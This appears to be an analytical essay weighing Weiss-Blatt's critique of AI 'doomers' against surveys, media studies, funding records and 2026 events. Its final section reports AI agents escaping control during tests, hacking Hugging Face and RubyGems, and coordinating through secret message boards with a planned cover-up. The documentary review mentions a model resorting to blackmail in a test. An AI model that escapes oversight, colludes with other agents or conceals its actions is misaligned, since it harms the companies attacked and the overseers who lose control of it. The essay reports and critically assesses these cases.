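She also missed some results that would have helped her. In 2022, 59% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, as did 55% in 2023. When the 2023 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. But about 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.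 Many of these researchers seem to think both that the public misunderstands AI and that the field should take its dangers more seriously.

### What a p(doom) figure depends on

Weiss-Blatt's follow-up is about a single survey. Other surveys have produced very different numbers, partly because they asked different people about different things.

In 2022 a forecasting project asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3% among its AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel of AI experts a related question about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended on how fast they were told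 to assume AI would advance by 2030.

People who work on the problem give some of the higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
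|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same project, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Conference authors, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Conference authors, 2022 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
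| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The summit figure is easily misused as an estimate of what experts in general believe. It fairly represents opinion among leaders of the safety movement, but people rarely attend such a meeting unless they already think the danger is worth their time, so a high number was almost guaranteed. The question also covered every cause, not just AI, and one attendee said that most of his probability came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

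The summit attendees may still be right. They may give high numbers because they joined a worried community, or they may have joined it because they studied the arguments and found them convincing. A survey can't show which explanation is correct. Among the conference authors, too, those who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

It is unclear how much the numbers mean. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but the 2023 forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude when the researchers first showed people examples of very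 unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results, since someone who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That seems right for the median, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat the exact figure as a measurement.

A p(doom) figure measures how worried a certain group is. As Grace argues, this is useful against the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, which the surveys refute. But the figure isn't the evidence of danger that Weiss-Blatt keeps asking for, and people who quote "10%" as though it were are appealing to authority.

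### Danger and extinction in the news

Newspapers helped spread the figure. By late May 2023, AI Impacts listed ten notable citations of its 2022 survey, five of them in the New York Times. This fits Weiss-Blatt's complaint that prestigious outlets had joined the tabloids in raising the alarm. But a handful of articles can't show what coverage was like overall, so researchers use content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts to measure how often themes, tones or sources appear.

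Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Labels for warnings became three times as common.

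The number of articles grew much faster, from about 130 a month to more than 840. That works out to roughly 50 articles a month that mentioned some danger before ChatGPT and 380 after. Readers therefore saw many more warnings about AI, mostly because there was much more coverage of AI overall.

A sentence about AI catching criminals can get a danger label too, so two people also read 400 of the labelled sentences to check whether AI was the source of the danger. They judged that it was in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues call the new tone "much more alarmist". They attribute the change largely to specific abuses such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also rose, from around 15% of the sentences to almost 30%. Some of these threats may be about extinction, which the researchers did not count separately.

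*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify the harms mentioned in English-language articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that includes human extinction, loss of control and AI-driven war. About half mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Articles that mentioned existential risks made up less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI originally collected.

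These numbers are also relevant to Weiss-Blatt's charge, in her blog post *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), that the lecture is "distracting people from the real issues", by which she means problems like deepfakes, bias and poor cybersecurity. If extinction had pushed such problems out of the news, we would not expect seven times as many articles about harms to society. It might still have taken some attention from them, and article counts don't measure what readers worried about afterwards.

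The 7% figure has its own weaknesses. It is an average over almost three years, so it could hide a peak in the spring of 2023. A passing mention counts as much as a cover story. The language model also made mistakes, and Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases human coders found.

A bigger difficulty in testing Weiss-Blatt's claim is that both teams lost articles behind paywalls. Ryazanov and colleagues dropped the New York Times for this reason, and Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles on their list. Weiss-Blatt's essay is mainly about the New York Times and TIME. The studies show that extinction was a minor theme in free news, but prestigious outlets may have given it more coverage.

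### Is it AI, or is it the news?

Journalists report bad news about most subjects, so the gloomy tone of an article about AI may have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested this by comparing 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 from the same outlets that were mainly about other subjects. They used two language models to identify each article's tone and its moral, the lesson a reader is supposed to take away.

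North American journalists drew cautionary lessons about AI more often than journalists in other regions, by about 15 percentage points. But they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. According to the researchers' statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for an article about another subject. In the other regions, an article about AI had a 13% to 15% chance of being negative.

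Piper and Pearman also report that the 15-point gap shrinks to 5 points once they adjust for each article's tone, and conclude that general negativity explains much of the caution. This conclusion is less convincing than the comparison with other subjects. An article warning that AI could ruin people's lives is negative because of the warning, so adjusting for tone removes part of what they want to measure. They also didn't count extinction stories, and their data end in September 2024.

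Weiss-Blatt's charge of panic is also a claim about how readers react. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel of Dutch people several times over the same period. They linked what each person had read to what the articles contained, so they could test whether people who saw more negative coverage became more negative themselves.

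The public learned about ChatGPT quickly, but the researchers found no clear sign of a moral panic in the newspapers or among the respondents. Exposure to the news had no effect on how people thought ChatGPT would affect society. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the press frightened the public, and it covers the months in which Weiss-Blatt wrote her essay and the follow-up. However, it covers only one small country and one product. A Dutch reader's terror at Yudkowsky's article in TIME would appear in the results only if it also changed his opinion of ChatGPT.

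## How later critics of the AI safety movement used the essay's arguments

In the 2023 essay, Weiss-Blatt said little about money beyond Musk's gifts to the Future of Life Institute. Over the next three years she made funding one of her main subjects, and her figures have circulated more widely than the essay.

### Half a billion dollars

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She used public grant records and left out money for more immediate concerns such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. Most of the half billion came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with Cari Tuna. A year later she put the total at $1.6 billion.

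Much of the increase isn't new spending. The larger total includes Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute at its full paper value. She also counts Open Philanthropy's grants for "Global Catastrophic Risks", a category that includes risks other than AI. Still, her figure for Open Philanthropy alone is about $780 million, so the sums are large even after large deductions.

A warning's funding doesn't show whether it is false, and someone who thinks AI may kill everyone would naturally spend money to prevent it. But the funding figures do matter when people count how many groups hold a view. Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of organisations, and if a few donors support most of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent groups. In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks journalists to report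 who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. That is good advice, and it applies equally to people who call the warnings a panic.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used the estimate differently. By Weiss-Blatt's account, he wrote in November 2023 that effective altruism had become "cultish" and that the half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one life per $5,000. But 100,000 is one in 80,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. If the money lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000, it saved more lives on average than malaria nets would have. Pinker could fairly reply that nobody can show it lowered the risk by that much.

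### The bait-and-switch charge

In April 2024 Weiss-Blatt argued that the founders of effective altruism had planned "from day one" to use global poverty to attract people and then move them on to AI. As evidence she cites posts from the movement's own forums and a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that the movement talked about poverty to newcomers and AI to insiders.

Some of the posts are damaging. In 2011 a senior member called "utilitymonster" wrote that an affiliated careers group should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered only to the extent that it eventually drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

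Other posts describe ordinary persuasion rather than a trick. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, observed in 2012 that new members often begin with poverty or animal suffering and then find the arguments about extinction convincing. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a 2019 guide that warned members about this "bait and switch" and advised them to mention a wide range of causes. Its warning suggests that the problem was real, but is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive.

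Weiss-Blatt shows that several influential members wanted to play down their priorities in front of newcomers. She doesn't show that the founders agreed on a plan, and she gives no example of money for malaria nets going to AI research. A recruit who felt misled would have good reason to be angry, but that has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

### Strict rules and a backlash

Weiss-Blatt's December 2024 article describes a cycle in which doomers frighten people, politicians respond with strict rules, and those who listened regret doing so. Her examples are the European Union's AI Act and SB-1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the AI Act, said the act had perhaps set the bar too high. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB-1047.

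These examples show that the rules had costs and opponents, but not that panic led to the rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, although Weiss-Blatt says that the Future of Life Institute later helped to extend it to general-purpose models. By her own account, Newsom still wanted regulation, as long as it was workable and based on evidence. Weiss-Blatt expected the Trump administration to be less receptive to doomers, but in May 2026 Fortune reported in a headline that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI.

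The limits that safety groups proposed for training AI give Weiss-Blatt better evidence. These were measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used to train a model. The Center for AI Safety wanted to ban open-source models above 10²³ FLOP, and other groups chose 10²⁵, a hundred times as much. Meta's Llama 2 was above the lower limit, and its release led to no catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt goes too far when she writes that all these proposals predicted doom above the limit, because a group can propose a limit as a precaution without predicting doom. But one protest group, Stop AI, did warn of doom above 10²³ FLOP on its website. It later dropped that warning and asked for a ban above 10²⁵, with life imprisonment for violations.

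### The Stop AI case

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alert about a Stop AI activist. The group identified him as its co-founder Sam Kirchner, and said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds and that he had renounced nonviolence. It feared he might get a weapon and use it against people who work on AI.

In an article the next month, Weiss-Blatt connected this to the group's language. Kirchner had said in a 2024 podcast that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". Another organiser had written that a response proportional to the danger would leave many AI developers with a bullet in the head. Weiss-Blatt had raised the risk of violence before this happened, asking on Twitter in December 2024 whether the movement was creating "the next Unabomber".

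The best reply is in a statement she reproduces. Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police, warned the companies, expelled him and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". One activist's conduct also can't show how talk of extinction affects people in general. Researchers would have to compare people who hear such talk with similar people who don't, and rule out other causes, such as the quarrel over money in this case.

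In her headline, Weiss-Blatt calls the case a wake-up call for doomer rhetoric, but her conclusion is more careful. She writes that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people could become radicalised. That is plausible for any movement that believes the stakes are this high, whether or not it is right. But the case fits badly with her charge that panic is a business. She notes that Stop AI, unlike most groups working on existential risk, had no money from the big donors, so some of the most violent language she found came from people who were earning little or nothing from it.

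### The review of "The AI Doc"

In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt reviewed "The AI Doc", a documentary in which the co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks experts what AI will do to the world. She accuses it of false balance, presenting two views as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, she objects that the film puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, whom she describes as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". The charge holds only if the question is already settled, but AI Impacts' surveys found researchers divided, and Roher also interviews Altman and Hassabis, who both signed the extinction statement.

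Weiss-Blatt then lists three falsehoods in the film:

- An interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts to get this result. Viewers should have heard that. Still, putting a model in a situation where it resorts to blackmail isn't the same as teaching it to blackmail.
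- Another interviewee says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She answers that consumer protection, employment and anti-discrimination laws already cover AI. But those laws cover sandwich shops too, and the shops also have to follow food safety rules. The EU's AI Act, which she had criticised as too strict, would have been a better counterexample.
- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. This is a serious error, but it has nothing to do with extinction.

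Weiss-Blatt is more persuasive about the film's ending, which shows a code that takes viewers to a campaign website. In a comment under the review, Weiss-Blatt says the site recruits for a movement led by Harris's Center for Humane Technology, with content from the Future of Life Institute. The institute had given Harris's centre $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion", which matters to viewers deciding whether to trust Harris as a neutral guide.

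Weiss-Blatt has since dealt more directly with the arguments about existential risk in her newsletter. The latest issue listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page in June 2026 covered a study of the assumptions behind 81 papers on the subject, and the 2023 essay contains nothing comparable.

### Who cites her, and for what

The clearest citation of the 2023 essay is by Weiss-Blatt herself. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), an Abundance Institute paper for policymakers, cites the essay as the source for a New York Times headline. Her co-authors are Adam Thierer, the analyst whose point about trade-offs she had used in her checklist, and Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy.

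The paper repeats the charges of panic marketing and panic-as-a-business, and replaces the seven criteria with four "telltale signs": quasi-religious language, references to dystopian films, calls for sweeping controls and silence about trade-offs. It is more careful than Weiss-Blatt's own articles. She and her colleagues accept that many critics of AI are level-headed, and they include the part about international agreements when they quote Yudkowsky's airstrike passage. They also name Buterin as a donor to the Future of Life Institute, though five months earlier she had written that Musk supplied nearly 90% of its funds.

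Other people cite her later work. The media researcher Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, credits her "AI panic" research with documenting a taste for frightening stories. But his *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also describes studies that found the opposite overall. In Britain in 2018, nearly 60% of news articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it qualifies her claim about 2023 but does not refute it.

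Her most powerful reader was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it, and pointed to her research. The phrase therefore has a documented link to her funding research, but not to the 2023 essay. She probably didn't change his mind, since *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) had described his position three months earlier.

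Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", but the two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show that. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. If billionaires had taught the public what to fear, one would expect extinction to rank higher. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, says that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from people working behind the scenes for years, not from "splashy public communications". That counts against the idea of a propaganda campaign, though people who worry about quiet influence in Washington may still object to such work.

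The industry-funded political committees that campaign on AI are not known to have cited Weiss-Blatt. Shared vocabulary isn't evidence of her influence. For example, TWiST Ticker's April 2026 newsletter *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* uses Sacks's phrase as a headline for a summary of a Washington Post report on groups that work with influencers, but it doesn't mention Weiss-Blatt.

Some critics reached similar conclusions separately. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) attacked Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington two months before her estimate appeared. The venture capital firm a16z compared fear of AI to past moral panics over electric light and cars. These critics disagree about the purpose of the fear. Naked Capitalism thought the donors were protecting Silicon Valley's profits, while Sacks, a technology investor,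 thinks they are holding the industry back.

### The marketing charge from the left

By September 2026, writers on the left were also making the marketing charge. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic reached many people on X, had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman, Musk and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei then called for AI development to slow down.

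In *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Spitfire News), the journalist Tenbarge (2026) calls such warnings a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. She also mentions many messages from anxious readers and from people who couldn't see what a company gains by saying it may wipe out humanity. These people had noticed a weak point that her argument shares with the charge against Altman.

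In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) says that the CEOs' warnings may be hype for investors, but that guessing at billionaires' motives could waste a lot of time. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction lets them avoid harms that people already know about, such as those from data centres and AI weapons. Weiss-Blatt also complained in 2023 that doomers distract from real problems, but the two would disagree about which problems are real, since Weiss-Blatt calls the alarm about data centres and drinking water "highly misleading".

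In his Prospect article the following month, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball blames the industry for the extinction story and the press for accepting it. He says journalists hardly questioned Coxon's claims because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. This is close to Weiss-Blatt's original charge against the New York Times and TIME. But Ball thinks the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth, which would mean they aren't just using it as a sales technique.

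The left is divided on this. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that AI poses existential risks, though it uses the term loosely enough to include extreme disruption of the labour market. The labour writer Nolan complains in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* that Amodei's company trained its models on his book without permission. He says this might make him angry at Amodei but has no bearing on what people should reasonably fear from AI.

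### Have events borne out the warnings?

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint in 2023 was that doomers had no evidence. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues that they now have some. He relies mainly on these events:

- In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company.
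- Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also escaped and hacked other companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's.
- In late August independent researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack. They had built secret message boards, where they planned the hack and a cover-up.
- In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a site that distributes code. Security researchers said that the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

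Futrelle also cites Coxon's warning and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. These are opinions, so they add no more evidence than the surveys do. The hacks are stronger evidence, because critics can no longer say, as they could in 2023, that AI systems escaping control and working together in secret is science fiction. But nobody died, and Futrelle says that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. The hacks support the step in the argument about losing control, but not the much larger step from there to extinction.

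The Dutch historian Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, relies more on forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who according to Bregman had "nothing to sell" at the time, correctly predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Bregman also cites more than 700 mathematics papers from OpenAI that solve hundreds of open problems, and an investigation of Anthropic by the research group METR. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

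Bregman's example of a sceptic is the technology writer Ed Zitron, who repeatedly predicted that AI would stall. An engineer who checked 26 of Zitron's predictions found that all but one were wrong. This is strong evidence against people who called AI a dead end, but Weiss-Blatt's essay made no such forecast. AI's progress does weaken her dismissal of the doomers' scenarios as science fiction, because those scenarios begin with very capable AI and the forecasters were right about how quickly it would arrive. Their accuracy about timing is much weaker evidence about whether such AI will turn on people.

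Foster (2026) replies to Bregman in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* that it is absurd to announce Armageddon and then tell people to call their representatives, protest and donate. Weiss-Blatt worries about the same mismatch between the danger and the remedy, because she fears that it will lead some believers to violence. But a weak remedy doesn't make the danger less real, and calling a senator may be the best option available to a citizen who believes Bregman.
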